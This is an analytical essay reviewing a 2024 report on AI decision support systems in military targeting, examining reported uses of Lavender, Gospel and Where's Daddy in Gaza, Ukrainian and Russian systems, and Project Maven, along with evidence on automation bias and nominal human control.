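# The 2024 AutoNorms and Center for War Studies Report on AI in Military Decision Support Systems

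## What the report is and what it counts as decision support

Armed forces have long used software to help people decide what to attack, and a growing share of it now learns from data instead of following fixed instructions. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the public evidence on this newer software and the arguments about its benefits and dangers. The Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark published the 45-page report in November 2024. Its three cases are the war in Gaza, the Russia-Ukraine war, and Project Maven, a United States programme that uses AI to find potential targets in drone footage and other data. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang worry most that a person can approve every target and still exercise very little judgement.

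All three authors worked on AutoNorms, a research project led by Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations and the Center's director. The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, paid for the report through its AutoNorms grant. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a profile of the project on the Council's website, puts the grant at €1,499,759 (Ruigrok, 2026).

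AutoNorms studies norms in the sense of shared understandings of appropriate behaviour, written or unwritten. Scholars of international relations usually look for new norms in public debate, for instance at the United Nations. Bode argues that armed forces also create norms through practice, as the way they design weapons, train people and fight gradually comes to count as normal. States used landmines, one of Bode's examples, for decades before they negotiated a convention on them. The project set out to trace such practices in China, Japan, Russia and the United States, and later added France and India. *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a progress report in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, concludes that practice has already produced a norm for weapons with autonomous features, which treats a reduced human role in decisions on force as appropriate. Because most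 of the relevant practice takes place out of public view, this conclusion is an inference from documents, conversations and past failures, and outsiders cannot easily test it.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had brought down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft. It found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with a small but impossibly complex role. Bode told Ruigrok that such supervisors sometimes have as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a target. The group therefore doubts the value of a "human in the loop", a person who must give approval before anyone uses force, because that person's presence does not indicate how good the decision is.

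### Weapons that act and systems that advise

In the 2024 report, Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the international debate's focus on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may matter more. AWS, once activated, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. They are the subject of the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The report instead examines AI decision support systems (AI DSS), which use machine learning to analyse data, make predictions or recommend actions to the people who decide on the use of force. Others have since made the same criticism of the debate, including Dorsey and Bo (2025) in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*.

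The Israeli Harpy, a munition that attacks radars, belongs to the first kind. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists it among weapons that choose the final target themselves, within limits people set in advance.

Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, belongs to the second. It reportedly took records of calls and movements from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people on how closely their habits matched those of couriers for terrorist groups. Its scores were one input among several for the people planning drone strikes and other operations, and Skynet fired no weapons itself. The scores could be badly wrong. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, scored highly because his journeys and contacts as a reporter resembled a courier's.

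The report cautions that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the person using it, and keeps the term only because it is widely used.

### Where software enters the targeting cycle

In targeting, staff find a possible target, identify, vet, approve and strike it, then assess the result and use what they learn in the next round. They can use software at almost any step.

At the start of the targeting process, AI sorts drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and location data, and marks objects or people of interest. During identification, it can estimate from someone's contacts whether that person belongs to an armed group, and how senior they are. During vetting, the military checks whether the target is lawful and what else the strike would destroy, and programs can estimate civilian damage. They can also propose a weapon based on the location, the weapon's likely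 effect and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when, against whom and with what force its personnel may act. Then a commander approves or refuses the strike.

Approval of a strike comes late in the targeting process. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Software that never recommends a strike can therefore still influence one by shaping what the commander sees. The report extends this point to logistics, where a program that decides which troops and weapons go where also indirectly affects how an army uses force. Several systems may also feed one another, so that the person at the end of the process sees only their combined result and has no single output to check.

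To order this variety the authors use three types, which they take from the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*, the report of an expert consultation by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy:

- Description and analysis: the system collects, organises and presents past data, for example as a map of enemy positions.
- Prediction and extrapolation: it finds patterns in past data and estimates how likely various outcomes are. Skynet's courier score fits here.
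- Prescription: it recommends a course of action, such as which weapon to use against which target.

One system can do all three.

The report also distinguishes machine learning from older, rule-based software. Rule-based programs follow steps that a programmer wrote down, and always give the same output for the same input. The report's example is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Militaries have used such tools for decades, and the report excludes them. It focuses on systems that extract statistical patterns from large datasets, often in ways that are hard to follow from input to output. Consistency alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of software, because a trained image classifier with fixed parameters also gives the same answer for the same picture. But nobody wrote the classifier's rule, so nobody can simply read it to see why the classifier labelled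 a lorry as a missile launcher.

### Agency, bias and the law

In the report, human agency means the capacity to understand a situation, decide deliberately and act on the decision, in a way that lets others assign responsibility. The definition comes from Bode's policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. Agency is distributed when people and machines jointly shape a decision, so that neither alone explains the outcome. For example, an analyst may choose from three options on a screen after the software has removed all the others.

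Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output and miss its mistakes. The report at one point equates it with trust in automated systems, which is too broad, since trusting a reliable instrument is not a bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. Human control is only nominal when someone formally approves a decision but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to judge it. The report calls this "rubber stamping".

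The legal standard is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. They may not target civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It does not forbid all civilian deaths.
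- Precautions oblige attackers to do what is feasible to minimise the risk to civilians, including checking what they are about to hit.

These duties fall on people, whatever software they use. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that each rule requires a judgement about a particular situation, and that such judgements are hard to turn into technical indicators. For example, a phone record can show whom someone called, but not whether the call makes that person a lawful target.

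### How the authors worked

The report draws on open sources up to September 2024: academic work, policy papers, journalism, company material and government statements. It also uses the researchers' observations from meetings, including sessions of the GGE on LAWS and the two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague and Seoul. The researchers had no privileged access to any of the systems and could not verify the accounts independently. The report calls its findings "indicative of trends rather than … a definitive description".

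The report selects its cases for their prominence in the debate and the amount of accessible information about them. That is reasonable for a review, but it limits what the cases can prove. Many of the examples come from Gaza because journalists reported most about it, so their number is weak evidence of how typical Israeli practice is. Cases selected this way can show that a problem is plausible and perhaps that it has occurred, but not how often it occurs across armed forces or whether some military has avoided it.

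### How well the categories hold

The report closes its survey with a table that sorts twelve systems into the three types. All twelve appear under description and analysis, and eight have no other label. The table also labels Skynet as prediction. Maven and two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, carry an added note that they recommend or identify potential targets. Several of the remaining labels do not fit the functions the report lists beside them.

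| System | Function listed | Type assigned | Type the definitions suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where's Daddy (Israel) | Tracks people already identified as targets and recommends when to strike | Description and analysis | Prescription |
| GIS Arta (Ukraine) | Assigns missions to artillery | Description and analysis | Prescription |
| Bylina (Russia) | Finds the most efficient way to jam radars and radios | Description and analysis | Prescription |
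| Alchemist (Israel) | Warns troops of possible attacks | Description and analysis | Prediction |

The authors warn that the types overlap and that their information is limited. But overlap would be a reason to give Where's Daddy two labels, and it has only one, which leaves out the recommendation. This matters because the report's main concern is that people will accept what a machine proposes, and a reader who relied on the table alone would conclude that most of these systems propose nothing.

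The distinction between rule-based software and systems that learn is just as shaky. The report acknowledges that it is unclear whether GIS Arta contains AI at all, and that some experts call it "traditional software". Kropyva, another Ukrainian artillery tool in the table, performs ballistic calculations, which sounds much closer to the formula for an aircraft's range than to a trained model. The report lists both as AI DSS even though it excludes automated tools. They may be good evidence that software speeds up artillery, but they are poor evidence of how soldiers handle the output of a system that learns.

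Wood and colleagues object more generally to this kind of looseness. In a February 2026 paper, they survey military uses of AI, from target selection to aircraft maintenance and office email, and argue that criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another. Facial recognition, for instance, may produce false matches or be biased by how people look, while a program that transcribes intercepted radio traffic may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Within decision support, they separate intelligence processing from target nomination, which they consider far more fraught because it lets people hand over the decision on who might live or die. They suggest that autonomous weapons may raise this particular worry less than advisory systems do, which is in tension with the Danish group's view that the two share similar underlying concerns about human agency.

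Wood and colleagues cite the 2024 report only as background and do not criticise it. In the report, Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that the concerns often depend on the type of system and its task, and they describe a disagreement on this point. One commentator accepts software that identifies targets for people to vet, but considers software that nominates targets unsafe, especially when there is too little time to correct errors. Another sees nothing inherently wrong with nomination, because staff and commanders must vet every target whatever its source. The report does not resolve the disagreement, and it makes its recommendations about AI DSS as a class.

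Treating the class as a whole has some merit. If most targeting is intelligence work, a mistake in a descriptive system can lead to a mistaken nomination, and Wood and colleagues grant in a footnote that both kinds of system can make the same mistakes. Their survey also largely sets aside the context of use, which the Danish report considers decisive. But a shared risk of error is not enough to support the claim about nominal control, which comes from air defence, where an operator has seconds to approve or reject a target. The claim applies well to software that presents targets for approval at a similar pace, whether or not that software learns, but much less well to a map of enemy positions that a planning staff can study for an afternoon and check against other sources.

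## Reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. In the war that followed, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used at least three AI DSS to help choose what and whom to bomb. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war. The sources are unnamed, so outsiders cannot judge their motives or tell how much of the military they saw.

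### From a score to a bombed house

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) merges data from many sources and recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The IDF first used it in 2021, during an earlier round of fighting in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that the military's AI-based target division had produced 100 new targets a day in that campaign, whereas staff had once produced about 50 a year.

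Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of the two groups. It looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. +972 Magazine found examples of such features in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, and its examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

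Lavender supplies names for the target list. Where's Daddy then tracks the phones of people on that list and alerts the military when they enter the family home. Gospel appears to work alongside these two systems, since it starts with buildings rather than people.

An early mistake in this sequence can carry through to the strike. Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, or gave them to a son or brother, who might then die in the target's place. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the IDF's digital tools and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

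### Two accounts of the human check

Abraham's sources said that Lavender was only an aid for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly linked 90 percent of them to Hamas. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name. For suspected junior militants, officers checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a recorded voice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target.

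The IDF rejects this account. Its reply of June 2024, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to study. Under the IDF's procedures, an analyst must identify every target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. The IDF updated the page in October 2026 and has kept to this position.

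The IDF mostly describes its rules, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did in the first weeks of the war, and officers can be careless even under strict rules. But the accounts conflict on whether the army authorised the shortcut. The IDF's word "database" is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold that staff choose. The officer did not name the system, and stressed that people take the final decision.

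Outside analysts have tried to reconcile the two versions. Christopher Elliott, whom Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, suggests that the IDF meant Lavender as a repository for looking up persons of interest, but that staff may have come to use it to validate targets. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, goes through the targeting cycle stage by stage in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Sylvia accepts that nobody can settle the facts without access to the systems, but thinks the sheer number of strikes makes thorough human analysis of each target unlikely. The figures that +972 Magazine collected do show a jump:

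| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The number of targets alone is weaker evidence of cursory checks than Sylvia suggests. The target division employed hundreds of people, so at 429 targets a day each would have had to prepare only one or two. The IDF also began the war with targets it had prepared earlier. The main evidence for cursory checks is therefore the testimony.

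Later reporting gives that testimony some support. The Washington Post found that senior IDF officers had debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary. The IDF told The Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to bystanders, and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on each recommendation, according to the NZ Herald's reprint. An officer could sign off after a 20-second check, so the requirement does little to show that the recommendations received enough scrutiny.

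Sylvia (2025) noted in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* that the IDF had still not opened the systems to outsiders. By then +972 had also reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model, trained on Palestinians' intercepted Arabic conversations, that analysts could question about particular people. Other reports described support for the IDF from Microsoft, Google and other American firms. In a later campaign in Iran and Lebanon, the commander of Matzpen, the IDF's operational data unit, told Ynetnews (*Seconds that save lives*) that everyone from headquarters to the individual soldier now worked from the same data. These accounts do not show how carefully people checked Lavender's targets in 2023.

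The Danish report is inconsistent about whether humans checked Lavender's targets. Its text repeats the claim that officers stopped cross-checking Lavender's list, but its summary table describes the targets of both Lavender and Gospel as "double-checked by humans". The table uses the same phrase for Project Maven, where it reflects what American officials say, but for Lavender it presents the disputed Israeli position as fact.

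### What the Lavender numbers imply

According to B., Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 percent had no real link to an armed group, that would be 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in under three days.

Both results depend on assumptions that may well be wrong. The first applies the error rate of one sample to the longest version of the list. Even if perfectly representative, a sample of 300 people would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2,400 to 5,000 errors. The threshold matters more. B. said that officers lowered it on days without enough targets, and that under looser definitions the system began to return police and civil defence workers. If the staff drew their sample at a stricter setting, the error rate when the list was longest was probably above 10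 percent.

The staff counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed wing. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the staff applied the same loose label to the sample, some of the people they counted as correctly identified were civilians. However, 3,700 is not a count of people killed by mistake, because the IDF did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and B. said that each strike still required an examination of the expected harm to bystanders.

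The 206-hour total is correct only if someone checked every name and everyone worked at B.'s pace, and it leaves out the time spent on that later examination. Spending a full hour on each person would take 37,000 hours, which 300 analysts working ten-hour days could complete in a little over twelve days. The IDF may not have had that many analysts available. But another of Abraham's sources, who defended the practice, said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower, which suggests that the short check was at least partly a choice.

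### Software, doctrine and the law

Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the destruction in Gaza did not result from the software's outputs or technical features as such. They attribute it to the way people and machines worked together under a particular targeting doctrine and particular rules of engagement. Three reported changes in those rules stand out:

- Before the war the IDF marked only senior commanders for killing at home. Afterwards it marked every suspected member of Hamas's armed wing.
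- Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Previously the army had allowed none for targets of that rank. For a senior commander it several times accepted more than 100.
- The army preferred to attack suspected junior militants at home, usually at night, with unguided bombs that could bring down the whole building.

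The report also points to the Dahiya Doctrine, which Israeli commanders developed after the 2006 war in Lebanon. It calls for overwhelming force against civilian and government infrastructure, to deter armed groups and turn the population against them. According to +972 Magazine, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets the IDF bombed in the first five days of the Gaza war were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, which sources said the army hit mainly to pressure civilians. The wholesale approval of Lavender's lists came more than a week later, so it cannot explain those strikes.

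The Lavender figures also support the report's argument. A 10 percent error rate means one wrongly chosen person for every ten targets. For every ten people targeted as junior militants, the reported rules allowed up to 150 or 200 civilian deaths. These are limits, not a count of actual deaths, but they suggest that even a perfectly accurate Lavender could have led to a great many civilian deaths.

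Even so, the report separates software from policy too sharply. Under the older procedure, an officer gathered evidence on each person and then located the home. This worked for a few dozen commanders, but Abraham's sources said that the army turned to automation because it could not handle tens of thousands of names that way. The software therefore made the looser policy practical. It also contained policy decisions. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher whose work the Asser Institute (2024) summarises, points out that the engineers who design such systems help determine who counts as a "Hamas operative" and which data represent one. Lowering a technical threshold for identifying operatives also changes whom an army may kill.

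The IDF had bombed family homes well before its reported use of Lavender in this war. +972 Magazine counted 606 people killed in such strikes during the 2014 campaign. Nadibaidze and colleagues give a United Nations figure of 742 people killed in their homes, but their footnote leads to a UN report on Syria, dated before the Gaza operation had ended.

The report raises legal concerns about precautions and proportionality, but does not claim that Gospel or Lavender is unlawful in itself. Checking only a target's sex is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, because it cannot reveal that a man is a civilian. An average accuracy of 90 percent does little to satisfy that duty, which concerns the particular person under attack. Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin add in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) that these systems offer statistical correlations that commanders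 only partly understand and so can hardly challenge.

A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians could replace the judgement that proportionality requires, though a numerical limit is not wrong in itself. As Sylvia notes, American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also used a set casualty figure. A limit can add a safeguard if it sends harder cases to a higher commander, but it removes the individual assessment if it automatically permits everything below it. The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike, while Abraham's sources describe something much closer to automatic permission. If the sources are right, the legal problem would remain even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

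### The death tolls

The report cites a UN snapshot for "an estimated civilian death toll of 41,020" from the war by September 2024, but that figure counts all reported deaths. It comes from Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, published at about the same time, correctly uses the ministry's data to report over 40,000 people killed.

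The report then gives 186,000 as a more realistic civilian toll. This number comes from a letter in *The Lancet* by Rasha Khatib, Martin McKee and Salim Yusuf. They took 37,396 reported deaths and assumed that for each direct death there would be four indirect ones, from causes such as disease and the collapse of health care. The result projects how many deaths of all kinds the war might eventually cause, not how many civilians had been killed by that date.

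Even after this correction, the civilian toll is large. In November 2023, when officials in Gaza had counted 14,800 deaths, the IDF estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Those figures imply that about four in five or more of the dead were not fighters. But no published toll shows how many people died in strikes suggested by Gospel or Lavender, so the tolls cannot be used to measure the software's effect.

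### Ukraine and Russia

Public reporting on the Russia-Ukraine war mostly covers drones, and much less is known about decision support systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the following systems as they stood in September 2024.

The best-known system in Ukraine comes from Palantir, an American software company. Its MetaConstellation tool combines commercial satellite images, heat sensors and drone footage, and lets users ask to see a particular place at a particular time. Ukrainian commanders use Palantir's software to build a digital model of the battlefield and locate Russian forces. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, has claimed the company is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he has an interest in saying so, and the report offers no independent measure.

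Ukrainian developers built several systems of their own:

- Kropyva began in 2014 as the work of a volunteer group, Army SOS. A scout enters a target's coordinates on an Android tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest artillery battery. Reportedly 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use it.
- GIS Arta collects reports of enemy positions from satellites, radio and other sources, and assigns fire missions to artillery units. Journalists have compared it to Uber, which matches passengers with nearby drivers.
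- Griselda processes intelligence from drones, satellites, social media and even hacked Russian databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said that information reaches the recipient 28 seconds after it appears in the system.
- Delta, which the defence ministry developed with NATO partners, puts real-time information on a shared map that commanders use to plan attacks. It was unclear how often they used it, or with what results.

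According to the report, Ukrainian officials credit such data analysis with helping to liberate several cities, including Kyiv. Russian forces reached Kyiv's outskirts but never captured the city. The claim also comes from officials in the middle of a war, and it does not include how often the systems were wrong.

There is even less evidence on Russia. Russian state-controlled media describe Acacia-M, an automated system that sends commanders data on enemy positions. In 2023 the state corporation Rostec presented a version called Acacia-E and claimed it could track 2,000 air targets and refresh the data every 3 to 10 seconds. It is uncertain whether the army can use it in Ukraine. Bylina, the jamming system, can reportedly choose how to suppress a signal without an operator. In October 2023, reports began to appear that Russia had used Bylina in Ukraine and lost some of the equipment.

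The report quotes Vitaliy Goncharuk, the author of a study of Ukrainian defence AI, as writing that only two to five seconds pass in practice between identifying a target and engaging it. Goncharuk warns that a human in the loop may then become a formality. This would be the clearest case of nominal human control outside Gaza, but the report does not say which system the figure describes. It fits a drone closing in on a vehicle much better than it fits Griselda, which needs 28 seconds to deliver its information, or an artillery program whose users must still aim and fire a gun. If the figure does describe such a drone, it is evidence about weapons and reveals little about how Ukrainian officers treat the output of decision support systems.

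### How the two cases differ

The evidence on Gaza comes largely from insiders who describe what went wrong, while most of the evidence on Ukraine comes from officials, developers and vendors who want to show that their systems work. This difference in sources could by itself make Ukrainian practice look better than it is. The lack of an investigation in Ukraine comparable to the one into Israel's Lavender system does not show that Ukrainian officers check their software's output carefully.

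The settings also differ. Israel had decades of surveillance data on Gaza, a small, densely populated territory whose armed groups had almost no air defences. Israeli aircraft often struck people at home. Ukraine mostly uses its systems to fight another army, although much of that fighting takes place in and around towns.

The systems used in Gaza and Ukraine differ most in purpose. Lavender estimates who someone is, and an officer with 20 seconds and a voice recording has no good way to check the estimate. Kropyva and GIS Arta mainly relay a target's location and which gun can reach it. Firing at the wrong location can also kill civilians, but a drone operator can often check the location before anyone fires. The reporting on Gaza therefore supports the report's concern about nominal human control much more than anything the report cites about Ukrainian decision support.

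## Project Maven, speed and the human check

The United States Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. By 2019 it had more than four million hours of footage from the Middle East. Thousands of people labelled images to train the first models, and by the end of 2017 intelligence units were using Maven against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. Google supplied expertise in computer vision, but its employees protested in 2018 and it let the contract lapse. Palantir then became the main contractor.

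Nadibaidze and colleagues' 2024 report describes Maven as doing much more than sorting video. Its interface, the Maven Smart System, puts drone and satellite images, infrared readings and location data on one map, where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped find the targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Moore stressed that people checked its recommendations and made the decisions.

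The Department of Defense later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not show whether Maven had picked out the target or whether it was a mistake.

The system has since taken on more of the targeting cycle. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user can select a target that the software has found, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. In the Danish report's terms, Maven is now prescriptive as well as descriptive. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that this expansion has made it harder to distinguish helping people decide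 from deciding for them. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that the system become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are scarce and old. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports these figures from the book. In 2024 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then produced Maven's image-recognition models, claimed that they met or exceeded human performance. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Neither the director nor CSIS gives an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often Maven's detections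 are wrong today.

### How approval could become a formality

Nadibaidze and colleagues accept that a person still approves each strike, but argue that the software changes the conditions under which that person decides, so that approval can become a formality. If a system presents only one target or a few courses of action, the user will find it hard to choose anything else. Speed leaves less time to notice what is missing or wrong. Automation bias makes the user less likely to look for such faults, especially when the output confirms an existing belief. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey add an action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better.

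The report's main evidence on Maven is a remark by a senior American targeting expert to Bloomberg. The expert described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." With the system, the expert could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

The quotation is better evidence for the argument than the figures. Two minutes was already a short time, and a faster pace does not necessarily mean less thought. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If the software gathers the data, an officer could spend more time thinking in 45 seconds than in the old two minutes. Knowing how many of the 80 targets the expert refused would help, but the number would be hard to interpret, because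 accepting all 80 is correct if all 80 are sound. The direct test is to include some wrong recommendations and count how many of them people catch.

### The case for speed

Military officials use the term "decision advantage" for the ability to process information and act before the enemy does. For example, an army that needs a day to find a missile launcher will miss it if the launcher moves every hour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people. The 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history, had more than 2,000. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it doesn't cover mistakes.

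The humanitarian case for AI is that people make terrible targeting mistakes without it. They get tired, leave video unwatched and fail to connect a warning in one database with a target in another. A system that shows a hospital and a proposed strike on the same map could prevent some of those mistakes. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that software can help militaries warn civilians to leave areas at risk. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

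People can also die when a crew rejects correct information from a system. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Whether civilians benefit depends largely on how commanders use the time the software saves. They can check each target more carefully or attack more targets. If a system halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but the military tripled the number of strikes, the number of wrong strikes would rise by half.

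### Experiments with bad advice

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that people are "prone to just accepting" what algorithms recommend (Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*). Experiments suggest that people do this, but in a minority of cases.

The Danish report cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to over-rely on the algorithm than people who knew a lot, a pattern similar to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are the most overconfident. A short introductory course on AI might therefore do more harm than good.

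Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment aged 25 or under who had attended university. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, well tested or still in testing, and right or wrong.

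The researchers measured over-reliance in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
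| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |

The second row is more relevant to targeting than the first because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. In the remaining rounds, cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer about one time in twelve, and members of the public did so almost one time in five.

Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This is probably wrong, because the figure counts everyone who did not switch and seems to include people who already had the right answer. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted, whether or not the cadet and the AI disagreed (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the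 nine experimental conditions). The true rate of aversion is therefore likely to be much lower, and the two groups may differ more than the table suggests.

The experiment also cannot show that training reduces over-reliance, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were much better at the task than the public, whose practice scores were little better than chance, and people who can see the answer have less reason to defer. The statistical estimate adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI tools became far more common. Cadets were also less likely than the public to switch answers when the adviser was human, so they may have been more confident in their own answers. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to choose at random which cadets receive it.

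The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the claim about testing is true, but a military can create over-reliance by overstating how well it has tested a system.

The experiment probably understates how common over-reliance would be with Maven. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user may see the yellow box first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Greater accuracy may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If Maven has improved as much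 as CSIS reports, its users may have become less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

### The campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

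Officers could have given final approval to a thousand targets in a day without rushing. Even at the old rate of 30 an hour each, two officers could get through them in about 17 hours. Planners had probably also prepared many of the opening targets before the war. Establishing what each building is and who is inside takes far longer than final approval, and no public account shows how much of that work people did themselves.

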